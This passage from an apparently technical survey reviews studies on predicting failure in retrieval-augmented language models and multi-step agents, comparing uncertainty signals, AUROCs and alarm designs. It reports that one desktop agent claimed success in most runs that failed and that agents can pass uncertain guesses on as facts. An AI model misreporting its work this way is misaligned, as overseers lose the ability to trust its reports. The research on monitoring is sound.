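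The Python task resembles the fourth Nobel outcome, since the model could answer most questions from memory. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters received only medical texts for the same programming questions and answered 80% correctly, compared with 81% without any documents. If a monitor had raised an alarm at every irrelevant document, about four out of five alarms would have been false.

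Averages over whole tasks can also hide cases where answer certainty fails to track accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested a model on health claims with three possible verdicts and split the claims by whether the model had judged them correctly without documents. With retrieval, it was right on 88% of the claims it had previously judged correctly and 27% of the others, but it kept almost the same number of possible verdicts for each group, averaging 2.59 and 2.69.

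Across RAG methods, higher accuracy went with lower uncertainty (correlation −0.76). This correlation compares method averages, so it doesn't show that uncertainty can identify wrong answers within one system. The benchmark also measures uncertainty only at the answer, so it can't show whether the retriever's scores would identify wrong answers better.

### More text and more confidence

A useless passage often makes a language model more confident, as a good one should. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) tested seven uncertainty measures on 3,000 questions from each of three factual datasets. Two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral, received no passage, an irrelevant passage, the results of a real search, or a passage chosen as relevant.

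On the PopQA dataset, every uncertainty measure fell when the models received an irrelevant passage. For Mistral, the approximate number of different answers among ten samples fell from 4.18 without a passage to 1.08 with one, whether the passage was relevant or irrelevant. Some of the agreement after irrelevant passages may come from repeated replies that the passage doesn't contain the answer, which would be less harmful than confident errors.

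Llama 2's extra confidence appears to have come from the questions where an irrelevant passage changed its answer, which are the ones where a warning would be most useful. Its average entropy fell from 1.29 to 1.11 over all PopQA questions, but hardly moved, from 0.90 to 0.91, on those where the passage left the answer unchanged.

Soudani and colleagues also set out five conditions that a good measure should meet:

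1. If the answer stays the same and the passage supports it, uncertainty falls.
2. If the answer stays the same and the passage contradicts it, uncertainty rises.
3. If the passage corrects a wrong answer, uncertainty falls.
4. If the model abandons a right answer that the passage supports and gives a wrong one, uncertainty rises.
5. If the answer stays the same and the passage is irrelevant, uncertainty stays about the same.

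The measures generally met the first and third conditions, which require uncertainty to fall, but none fully met the other three. For example, when Llama 2 switched from a right answer to a wrong one with a keyword retriever, its semantic entropy fell from 4.15 to 3.55. If uncertainty falls after almost any passage is retrieved, the fall is weak evidence that the answer is right.

In the main test, the researchers inferred whether a passage supported an answer from whether the answer was correct. Some violations of the fourth condition may therefore involve passages that did support a wrong answer. A second version of the test, which compared the passage's text with the answer, gave similar results.

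Stated confidence can rise in the same way. *NOVA* (2026) placed extra passages beside one that contained the right answer. Average confidence rose when the extra passages were irrelevant or merely on the same topic, and calibration got worse. Passages that contradicted the right one harmed calibration most, leaving stated confidence largely unrelated to correctness.

Unhelpful text doesn't always raise confidence. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) gave models ten passages, all unhelpful. Accuracy generally fell and confidence became more spread out, as it should. Calibration still got worse, as it did in the other study, but replacing one of the ten passages with a helpful one made the model extremely well calibrated.

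### Checking the answer against its passage

Soudani and colleagues improved the standard measures by adding a check on whether the passage supports the answer. They multiply the uncertainty by a factor:

corrected uncertainty = (1.2 − α) × uncertainty

α = 0.05a + 0.05b + 0.90c

Here a measures whether the answers with and without the passage agree, b measures how well the passage supports the answer given without it, and c measures how well the passage supports the final answer. Each lies between 0 and 1. The factor is 0.2 when all three are 1 and 1.2 when all three are 0, so an unsupported answer can have six times the uncertainty of a supported one.

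With a small fact-checking model judging support, the AUROC of Llama 2's semantic entropy for detecting wrong answers rose on all three datasets, from 0.64–0.73 to 0.72–0.80. Almost all the weight in α falls on c, which compares one module's output with another's, a comparison that neither the retriever nor the language model outputs. In robot manipulation, too, signals from the separate inputs failed to reveal an instruction that didn't fit the scene.

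A support check should catch the misread Nobel passage. It catches the wrong-year passage only if it considers the year in the question, because the passage supports the statement that Dylan won the prize. The five conditions also assume that the passage is accurate. If the passage is false, a support check will make the system more confident in a false answer.

Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, use two separate checks. The first keeps only passages that probably come from the correct source, and the second estimates whether the answer is consistent with them. Separating the checks could help an engineer see which module is at fault. The first check improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets. Its statistical guarantee holds only if the calibration examples and new questions are interchangeable,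 which depends on how the retriever works.

### Changing the query, the documents and the reasoning

If every sampled answer relies on the same passage, agreement can't reveal that the passage was wrong. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, therefore disturb the search as well. Their method, R2C, is for systems that alternate between reasoning and searching before they answer. It first records the system's normal run, then starts new runs from it, each with one random change:

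- It rewords a search query.
- It tells the model to treat the information found so far as unhelpful and to search again.
- It asks the model to check whether the final answer fits the documents and the question, and to continue searching if it doesn't.

The confidence is the share of altered runs that end with the original answer. If the original answer is "Bob Dylan" and seven of ten altered runs agree, the confidence is 0.7. A reworded search may find the passage on the 2017 prize, so that the runs no longer all agree on a wrong answer.

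The researchers tested R2C with five search systems and 500 questions from each of three datasets, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. These are the average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.488 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.575 |
| Agreement, with the retrieved documents kept fixed | 0.706 |
| Agreement, starting again from the question | 0.743 |
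| Agreement, restarting from a random step | 0.765 |
| The model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.767 |
| R2C | 0.820 |

Among the methods based on agreement between runs, the one that kept the documents fixed did worst on average. It used about 6 different documents per question, while R2C used about 25. This fits the idea that testing the answer should include testing the search, although the methods differ in other ways. There were exceptions, such as one system on the Musique dataset, where keeping the documents fixed scored 0.813 and R2C scored 0.758.

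R2C combines the results of all three changes into one number, so it doesn't show which module is at fault. Soudani and colleagues state that they measure total uncertainty without separating its sources. Keeping the three results separate wouldn't fully solve the problem, because rewording the query also changes what the language model reads.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) presents LeMUQ, a method for questions about pictures. LeMUQ recalculates the probability of the model's answer without the picture, without the retrieved text, and without both. A small trained network combines these probabilities with the original one to predict whether the answer is right.

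LeMUQ had an average AUROC of 0.880 across two datasets, two models and three retrievers, compared with 0.843 for a similar trained network that used only the original probability. Leaving out any one of LeMUQ's four sets of probabilities lowered its average by at most 0.007, so none was essential. LeMUQ's network also takes the retrieved text as input, which may account for part of its lead. When trained on answers from one model, Qwen3, and tested on the other, LLaVA, LeMUQ did worse than the simpler network.

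LeMUQ also returns a single score. Even if it reported the separate probabilities, they would show which input an answer depended on, not where an error began. If "Bob Dylan" becomes unlikely once the passage is removed, the model relied on the passage. But "Kazuo Ishiguro" also becomes unlikely without the passage when a model that can't recall the winner has used the right passage correctly.

In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) report results separately for each source of uncertainty, though without a retriever. They vary the wording of the question, the model's parameters and the random sampling one at a time, and match each kind of uncertainty to a remedy. For example, disagreement between differently trained copies of the model suggests that it lacks knowledge and needs retrieval.

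On factual questions, random sampling predicted failure best for Llama 3 (AUROC 0.731), while rewording did best for the larger Gemma 3 (0.761). Disagreement between copies did no better than chance for either model, so it would have been a poor guide to when the model needed to look something up. Taparia and colleagues warn that the three parts overlap and don't add up to a total.

A convincing test of whether the scores can locate a fault would insert known faults, for example by replacing the passage on the 2017 prize with the one on the 2016 prize, and check which score changes. Engineers who have a passage they know to be correct can also give it to the model and see whether the answer improves. If it does, retrieval was at least partly at fault.

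### Retrieval scores compared with answer confidence

Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, directly compare retrieval-side and generation-side signals. They had Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answer 3,610 questions that people had typed into a search engine, giving it the two highest-ranked passages for each question. They calculated the rank correlation between each signal and answer quality, measured by the answer's overlap with the correct one.

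| Signal | Keyword retriever | Keyword retriever with reranker | Embedding retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five retrieval signals combined | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Neither the retrieval signals nor perplexity was clearly better. Adding the retrieval signals to perplexity raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, but even the combined correlations are modest, and many bad answers would still look safe.

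Individual retrieval scores were less reliable than the combination. A measure based on the spread of the scores had a correlation of 0.12 when the system used the embedding retriever and −0.13 when it used the reranker, so an alarm designed for one could rank failure risk in reverse with the other. The correlation for the top passage's score was more stable, at 0.16 to 0.23.

As the number of passages rose from two to ten, the retrieval signals became less informative and perplexity became more informative, until combining them was hardly better than using perplexity alone. Tian and colleagues attribute the decline in the retrieval signals to the difficulty of analysing long combined texts. The better monitoring point can therefore depend on the number of passages, even if the modules stay the same.

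The retrieval signals had correlations of 0.20 to 0.22 with how much the passages improved the answer over one given without them, and perplexity had correlations of 0.14 to 0.15. Both correlated less strongly with this improvement than with answer quality, because the improvement also depends on what the model could answer from memory. In one example, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar as the basketball player with the most MVP awards, but got the answer wrong after reading a relevant passage that described his record without giving his name.

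The comparison covers one dataset and one fairly old model. It also omits agreement among sampled answers, which did much better than entropy in the R2C tests. Adding the retriever's signal might have helped less if the generation-side signal had been stronger.

### Retrieval and failure in code generation

In code generation, a failed test is a clearer sign of failure than a partly matching answer. *Beyond "What to Retrieve"* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) studied a system that searches a software project for existing functions, surrounding code and similar examples before it writes a new function. The study used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

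An uncertainty score for the retrieved functions detected the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.735 for GPT and 0.791 for Gemini. But in 13 tasks where the GPT version had retrieved exactly the right functions, three of the resulting programs still failed their tests, and even a perfect monitor of retrieval would have missed those failures.

The system's overall uncertainty predicted failed programs with an AUROC of 0.905 for Gemini and 0.167 for GPT. The GPT result is far below chance, so failed programs tended to have lower uncertainty than successful ones with GPT. These figures come from only ten tasks, but they are a good reason to retest a signal after changing the language model.

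Sah and colleagues also used uncertainty to filter the retrieved material. On 32 tasks with GPT, the full system produced a correct program 78% of the time, compared with 56% for ordinary retrieval. A simpler system also reached 78%. It had no uncertainty filter, but it ran the tests on each program and tried to repair failures. With Gemini, the simpler system reached 84% and the full system 78%, though that difference could be due to chance.

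On ten further tasks with incomplete information about the project, the simpler system using GPT solved all ten, while the full system using GPT solved only four. The researchers suggest that the filter removed useful material. When little else was available, uncertainty about a retrieved item was a poor reason to discard it.

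## Early and late confidence in language-model agents

A language-model agent may take dozens of steps before it answers, such as searching the web, opening pages or running commands on a computer. Each step's result becomes part of the next step's input, so the steps act as modules in a long chain, with the first search far upstream of the final answer. The model can state its confidence at every step, so an engineer has to decide which of these numbers to trust as a warning of failure.

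An early warning of failure would be the most valuable, because every further step costs money and may do damage. But after an early step, many steps remain that could repair a mistake or ruin a good start.

### Confidence during long searches

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's confidence at different points in a run predicts failure. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run to get their word probabilities. Each model had a search engine and a tool for reading web pages. The 646 questions came from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which ask for obscure facts that take persistent searching, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Each model tried every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per run. A run counted as a failure if its final answer was wrong.

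At every step, the model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The researchers then measured how well the confidence at each stage separated runs that would fail from runs that would succeed, using only runs with at least 11 steps. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three sets of questions:

| Model | Success rate | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion parameters) | 41% | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
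| Qwen3.5 (122 billion) | 39% | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| GLM-4.7 (355 billion) | 38% | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (671 billion) | 50% | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion) | 62% | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.820 |

At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal averaged more than 0.60, although Kimi K2.6 did somewhat better than this average. Even after 90% of the run, no signal reached 0.70.

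Flagging every run whose confidence was below 90 at the halfway point would have caught 96% of the failures. But this rule would have flagged nearly every run, and its precision would have been 64%, close to the 62% of all runs that failed. Applied at the end of the run, the same rule caught 76% of the failures with a precision of 88%.

Signals based on word probabilities did worse than stated confidence at every stage. The perplexity of the final step had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.85, depending on the model and the questions. A trained classifier that combined five signals never beat stated confidence alone. Using the lowest confidence so far, instead of the latest, raised the average AUROC at the halfway point only from 0.60 to 0.62.

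In the main runs, the model rated the chance that its next action would find relevant information, which can be high even in a run that ends with a wrong answer. To check whether this wording explained the weak early results, Li and colleagues also asked the larger Qwen model, in two different ways, for the probability that its current path would lead to the right answer. These ratings also predicted failure poorly for most of the run and much better at the end.

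### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to *path switching*, in which the agent abandons one line of search for another. Its earlier confidence then applies to a path that no longer matters. In one example, the agent has to identify Francis L. Bartels from the clues that he was a headmaster in the 1940s to 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

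| Step | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for a headmaster who became an ambassador | 70 |
| 2 | Searches for the same thing in other words | 65 |
| 3 | Switches to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60 |
| 4 | Switches again, combining the laureate, the school and the ambassador | 55 |
| 5 | Opens the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85 |
| 6 | Searches for Nobel laureates from his school | 90 |
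| 7 | Confirms the answer | 95 |

Confidence was lowest at step 4, the search that led to the answer. An alarm for confidence below 60 would have interrupted the agent just before it found the right man.

The researchers counted switches by searching the agents' reasoning for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". A manual check showed that almost every detected switch was real, but the search missed about a quarter of all switches. The search found at least one switch in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, 69.7% of runs on the Chinese questions and 36.9% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. The average BrowseComp run contained 8.5 switches.

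In the five steps before the last switch, the rank correlation between confidence and a correct answer stayed below 0.15 for every model and set of questions. Five steps after the switch, it was between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions might cause both more switching and less reliable confidence, so the researchers also grouped BrowseComp questions by how often GLM-4.7 answered them correctly. The AUROC rose after the last switch in every group, including from 0.490 to 0.742 on the hardest questions.

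These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has gathered more evidence, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Early confidence was also a weak signal on Humanity's Last Exam, where most runs had no detected switch. A monitor can't wait for the last switch either, because nobody knows which switch is the last until the run ends.

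### Interrupting a run or starting again

Acting on an unreliable early signal can do harm. Li and colleagues compared two earlier methods that use stated confidence at different times. The first pauses the agent whenever its confidence falls below 80 and makes it reflect and plan again. The second lets the agent finish. If its final confidence is below 90, the agent is told that its answer was probably wrong and starts again, for up to ten attempts in total.

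For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models tested and on all three question sets. The methods differ in what they do as well as when they do it, so the advantage may come partly from the fresh start. Restarting the same number of randomly chosen runs would show how much the final confidence contributed.

Starting again also requires that the first attempt did no lasting harm. An agent can repeat a web search, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. A signal that arrives with the final answer comes too late to prevent that kind of mistake.

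Mid-run confidence seems to work better when actions leave lasting changes. Li and colleagues tested three of the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks in which the agent types commands into a computer. Halfway through these runs, the AUROC of stated confidence was already 0.66 to 0.78. Agents also switched paths less often, averaging 2.1 switches per run. The researchers suggest that changed files constrain what the agent can do next, so an early mistake is more likely to persist. Another possible reason is that failed commands return error messages, which give the agent early evidence about its progress.

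### Warnings from the agent's behaviour

An agent's actions can signal failure before its stated confidence does. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, read the record of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs up to a given point and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's monitoring had an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.560 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence. At the end, stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with 0.806 for the monitoring.

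The number of path switches might also be a useful warning. GLM-4.7 averaged 10.6 switches on questions it rarely got right and 3.2 on those it usually got right. A single switch makes earlier confidence out of date, but many switches suggest that the agent is stuck.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an alarm for agents that operate a desktop computer. Its agent has three modules. A gate first checks whether the task is possible, a planner then writes a plan, and an executor carries it out by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The agent succeeded on 290 of 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and failed on the other 71.

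The executor's own reports gave almost no warning of failure. It reported success in 64 of the 71 failures and never used the command for reporting failure. Its reports of success were correct 80.7% of the time, barely above the overall success rate of 80.3%. This is consistent with the good results for final confidence in the search tasks, because a numerical score can show doubt that a bare claim of success can't.

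CURA ignores the claim and computes six signals at every step. They include the number of words written, phrases such as "going in circles", and how far the step's timing and screen changes depart from those in successful runs. CURA standardises the signals and adds them up to a score S for the step, then keeps a running total W:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when W reaches a limit, for example 16.97. If every step scores 2, W grows by 1.5 per step and the alarm goes off at the twelfth step. If one step scores 6 and the following steps score −1, W rises to 5.5 and returns to zero four steps later, without setting off the alarm.

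Like a conformal threshold, the alarm's limit comes from successful runs only and bounds false alarms but not missed failures. The method guarantees with 95% confidence that the alarm goes off in no more than a chosen share of successful runs. With that share set at 10%, the alarm caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6% of the successes. With the share set at 20%, it caught 60.6%, typically 19 steps before the end. When a stronger model replaced the planner, the false-alarm rate tripled, so engineers have to set the limit again after such a change.

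Much of CURA's information comes from the length of the run, since failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones. Once a run was over, the total amount of text the agent had written predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.802. CURA's combined score reached 0.828, a difference that could be due to chance. CURA's advantage was clearer during the run. In a stricter test that set aside some successful runs to check the false-alarm rate, CURA caught 41% of the failed runs at the 10% setting and 56% at the 20% setting, compared with 34% and 38% for an alarm based only on the amount of text. With 71 failures, the difference at the 10% setting is about five runs.

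Kumar and colleagues also tested a language model that judged single screenshots, which did no better than chance. Word probabilities didn't improve failure prediction beyond what run length alone achieved. Together with the uneven results for perplexity in the search tasks, this suggests that engineers shouldn't assume word probabilities will give them a useful warning of failure.

CURA works best when an agent struggles for a long time. At the 10% setting, it caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications, 22% on browser tasks, and none on document or media-player tasks. In most of the failures it missed, the agent finished quickly and confidently but falsely claimed success.

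Signals from the gate and planner partly predicted failure before the executor acted. The gate's signals alone had an AUROC of 0.69, and adding the planner's raised it to 0.74. By the fifteenth step of execution, the AUROC was 0.81. The early signals mainly measured effort, such as the length of the plan and the time the gate took, so they probably identify difficult tasks. They can help decide which tasks to give to a stronger model, but they don't show whether a particular attempt has gone wrong. The number of training demonstrations had the same limitation in the robot experiments.

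The researchers then used the alarm, at the 20% setting, to trigger a stronger model that could correct the agent or make it plan again. When they reran 70 of the failed tasks, the alarm went off in 38, and 23 of the tasks succeeded. Giving all 70 tasks to a stronger planner from the start also rescued 23. In both cases, 13 of the rescues could be due to normal variation between runs. The alarm had also gone off in 46 of the original successes, and 8 of those failed when the stronger model intervened, so total successes rose by 15, from 290 to 305.

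### Passing uncertainty from step to step

A monitor can combine the confidence signals from all the steps instead of watching only one. The simplest way is to multiply the steps' probabilities of success. For a run of fifty steps with a 99% chance each, this gives a 61% chance of success.

As with Baral's position and speed estimates, multiplying the steps' confidences gives the wrong probability of success if their errors are related, even when each step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives 25%, but the run succeeds half the time if the steps always succeed together, and never if one succeeds only when the other fails. Multiplying also assumes that no mistake can be repaired, which is often false for an agent that can search again.

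In their measurements on real runs, with four models and up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over all stages of a run also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late steps.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give more weight to the steps where the agent seems to have lost its way. If step i has uncertainty Uᵢ and weight Wᵢ, the uncertainty of a run with N steps is

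U = √( (1/N) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)² )

Squaring makes one very uncertain step count for more than it would in an ordinary average. For example, four steps with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.35. The formula gives 0.44 with equal weights and 0.82 if the third step gets twice the weight of the others.

The uncertainties come from word probabilities. For the weights, a small language model measures how far the run has moved from the question and how far the latest result is from what the agent was trying to do. A statistical model trained on steps labelled by people uses these distances to estimate whether the agent is on track, somewhat off track or far off track.

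The weights helped a lot in some tests and not at all in others. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the weighted formula had an AUROC of 0.787 for detecting wrong answers with the smaller Llama 3 model. The best single-step measure reached 0.599, and the formula with equal weights reached 0.584. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, the weights did not improve the result (0.778, compared with 0.782 for equal weights). The comparisons don't include a score made from the weights alone, so the distances may account for most of SAUP's advantage where it does well.

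Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty of each decision into a part that belongs to the decision itself and a part that it inherits. For decision yₜ in a task x, the split is

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + Σ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The first term on the right is the entropy that remains once all earlier decisions are known. The sum runs over those decisions yᵢ, and each of its terms is a *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing yᵢ reduces the uncertainty about yₜ.

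Suppose an agent has to find a file and is equally likely to look in folder A or folder B. Once it has chosen a folder, it is certain which command to type. The second step adds no uncertainty, but 1 bit carries over from the first. If a monitor measured only the uncertainty added at the second step, the agent would seem completely sure even though it had guessed the folder.

Inherited uncertainty is hard to calculate, so UProp estimates it by sampling. By default, it runs the whole task ten times and draws ten possible decisions at every step. A step passes little uncertainty to the next if its possible decisions are all alike, and more if they vary widely.

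UProp's AUROC averaged 0.771 on operating-system tasks, compared with 0.748 for the best competing measure, and 0.628 on StrategyQA, compared with 0.593. Leaving out the inherited part lowered the AUROC on the operating-system tasks by 0.044 to 0.067, depending on the model. The inherited part also made up most of the total in later steps, partly because the formula adds a term for every earlier decision. Duan and colleagues adjust for this when they compare runs of different lengths. The bigger obstacle is that an agent changing real files or sending real messages can't do its task ten times to measure its uncertainty.

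In their survey, Lin and colleagues treat SAUP and UProp as alternatives to simple multiplication and note that both can identify the decisions that matter most. Li and colleagues object that both methods assume intermediate steps contain useful information but do not measure how well the signal predicts failure as a run progresses.

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, did run such a test. They argue that a step often depends on a much earlier one, so their method, RUPA, links steps by how they are related. For example, it links a search to an earlier search that it repeats, or an action to an error message that it should have taken into account. The risk at step t is

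Rₜ = Uₜ + 0.7Gₜ + 0.3mₜ

Here Uₜ is the step's own uncertainty, which comes from word probabilities for the model's steps and from signs such as errors, empty results and contradictions for tool results. Gₜ is a weighted average of the risk at the linked earlier steps, adjusted for how far the agent has strayed from its goal. The last term, mₜ, is an average over all earlier steps that gives less weight to older ones.

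The weight of a link depends on its type and falls by a fifth for each additional step of distance. A link to a repeated action has a strength of 0.95, a link to conflicting feedback 0.85, and an ordinary link to the previous step 0.35. If two links are equally reliable, a link to the same action three steps earlier gets a weight of 0.95 × 0.8² = 0.61, more than an ordinary link to the previous step.

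The researchers justify these choices with an analysis of failed runs, in which the riskiest step usually repeated earlier actions or made no progress. The analysis covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show that successful agents repeat themselves less. The main results are better evidence, since replacing the links with random ones lowered one model's average AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681.

The tests covered customer-service conversations, command-line tasks and general research questions. They also put SAUP and UProp to work on newer models and other kinds of tasks. These are the average AUROCs:

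| Model | Entropy | SAUP | UProp | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.608 | 0.595 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.780 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.718 |

RUPA had the best average for every model, but the choice of model affected the scores much more than the choice of method. Even plain entropy did well with Gemma 4 31B. No method did well with GPT-OSS-120B, and none scored above 0.5 on that model's command-line tasks. RUPA also lost some individual comparisons, such as the customer-service conversations with GPT-OSS-120B, where it scored 0.577 and UProp scored 0.716.

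When Ma and colleagues cut MiniMax's runs short, RUPA predicted failure from the first part of a run better than the other methods did. It also helped with runs that looked confident. Among the research runs with the lowest entropy, RUPA had an AUROC of about 0.85, while measures based on word probabilities performed at chance. So the links between steps contained information that the word probabilities lacked. These comparisons don't include stated confidence or a simple count of steps, which are the easiest signals for an engineer to use instead.

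### Which agent in a team

Some systems divide a task among several agents, which may run on different models. To repair such a system, an engineer needs to know whether the agent that made the decisive mistake was also the one that looked uncertain.

An agent's confidence late in a task is probably often a poor signal of failure risk, because agents usually pass on a conclusion without the doubts behind it. Lin and colleagues describe how an agent can store an uncertain guess in its memory and later present it as a fact. If another agent reads that memory, it may be confident in everything it does with the guess.

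In one of CURA's failures, on a document-editing task, the planner made wrong assumptions about the required style. The executor followed the plan correctly, and the result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When the researchers gave the same executor the right content, it scored 0.99. The decisive mistake was therefore in the plan, but nothing in the agent's behaviour distinguished the bad run from the good one.

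Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict which failures a better planner would fix, but the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.59, close to chance. Signals that predicted fairly well whether a run would fail were almost no help in determining whether the planner had caused the failure.

In other teams, several agents answer the same question and discuss it. Some methods weight each agent's vote by its confidence, which helps only if the more confident agents are more often right. Lin and colleagues also cite work that tries to identify confidently wrong debaters from their word probabilities. Giving these debaters more weight would make the team's answer worse.

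Agreement between agents can also mislead. Suppose three agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely to be right. If they work independently and all say yes, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. If two of them copied the first, the same three votes leave the probability at 80%. Even without copying, agents built on the same model may miss the same things, as the two copies in Bhardwaj and colleagues' missions seemed to.

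Lin and colleagues describe a method that reconstructs which agents influenced each other and checks whether each would have voted differently without the others' messages. It corrects the team's confidence in its answer by giving less weight to votes that would have changed. Researchers could find out whether the agent at fault had looked uncertain by replacing one agent's output at a time with a correct one, as Kumar and colleagues did with the document, and comparing the change in the result with that agent's original confidence.

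## How to choose which module to monitor

Choosing a module to monitor requires comparing many runs, because the signal has to predict failures that haven't happened yet. Replacing one agent's output with a correct one can explain why a run failed, but only after the failure.

### Eight steps

1. Fix the failure endpoint. Every later step compares signals with it, and a different endpoint can change the ranking. In Deglurkar and colleagues' tests, one planner tolerated every error under one endpoint and none under another.
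2. Log every module's signals, with their times, alongside the outcome of the run. All modules need the same runs, or an easy set of runs could make one of them look better. Some runs should be ordinary and some shifted, including shifts that the system handles well, because only benign shifts expose a novelty score's false alarms. Each module's own error is also worth logging. For a car's controller, *MoDitector* compares the actual movement with the planned one, so that a bad plan doesn't count against the controller.
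3. Measure how well each signal predicts the endpoint. Try both a novelty score and a trained probe at each module, so that a difference in training isn't mistaken for one in position.
4. Test what each signal adds to the others by comparing a monitor with and without it, as the audit of VAD did. A good predictor may only repeat what the system already reports.
5. Repeat the measurements within each operating regime, such as straight roads and turns. A signal can score well overall just by recognising the regime in which most failures happen.
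6. Check the lead time against the time that the fallback needs. Sinha and colleagues call for monitors that draw on the whole system and detect trouble before a failure occurs, since a later alarm only records it.
7. Set the alarm limits from the costs of a missed failure and of an unnecessary intervention, and use runs that play no part in the final test. Limits fitted to the test runs will look better than they are.
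8. Repeat the test after any module changes. Guérin and colleagues define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right, and an ideal monitor rejects everything outside that set. A new network has a different scope, so even a perfect monitor of the old one can be wrong about it. The same goes for a change elsewhere in the chain: CURA's false-alarm rate tripled when a stronger model took over the planning.

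It can make sense to monitor more than one module. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring at several levels, from the data through the components to the whole system. An extra alarm is worth adding only if its benefit outweighs the false alarms it brings.

### A worked example with two alarms

In this invented example, a warehouse robot makes 10,000 runs, 200 of which end in a collision. An upstream alarm, based on how novel the camera images are, goes off in 1,000 runs, 40 of which end in a collision. A downstream alarm, based on the planned path, goes off in 300 runs, 120 of which end in a collision. Both alarms go off in 50 runs, 30 of which end in a collision.

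| Rule | Runs with an alarm | Collisions caught | Precision | Recall | Caught at least 1 second ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream alarm | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 20% | 40 |
| Downstream alarm | 300 | 120 | 40% | 60% | 0 |
| Either alarm | 1,250 | 130 | 10.4% | 65% | 40 |
| Both alarms | 50 | 30 | 60% | 15% | 0 |

If we ignore the last column, the downstream alarm is clearly better than the upstream one, whose precision is only twice the overall collision rate of 2%. Responding to either alarm catches 10 more collisions than responding to the downstream alarm alone, but it interrupts 950 more runs. If all interruptions are equally harmful and every caught collision is avoidable, adding the upstream alarm is worthwhile only when a collision is more than 95 times as harmful as an interruption.

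That result depends heavily on the overlap. If the two alarms caught no collisions in common, responding to either one would catch 160. If the downstream alarm already caught all 40 of the upstream alarm's collisions, the upstream alarm would add only false alarms. The engineers can't tell which case applies from each alarm's precision and recall alone, so they need both signals from the same runs.

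Now suppose that the upstream alarm comes 3 seconds before a collision, the downstream alarm comes 0.5 seconds before, and the robot needs 1 second to stop. The downstream alarm comes too late to prevent any collisions, while the upstream alarm can prevent 40, with 25 interruptions for each collision prevented. The upstream alarm is therefore the better monitor, even though it is the weaker predictor. Stopping on either alarm also prevents 40 collisions but causes 250 more interruptions. Requiring both alarms prevents none, because the robot has to wait for the later one. FIPER's warnings on robot arms came later for the same reason.

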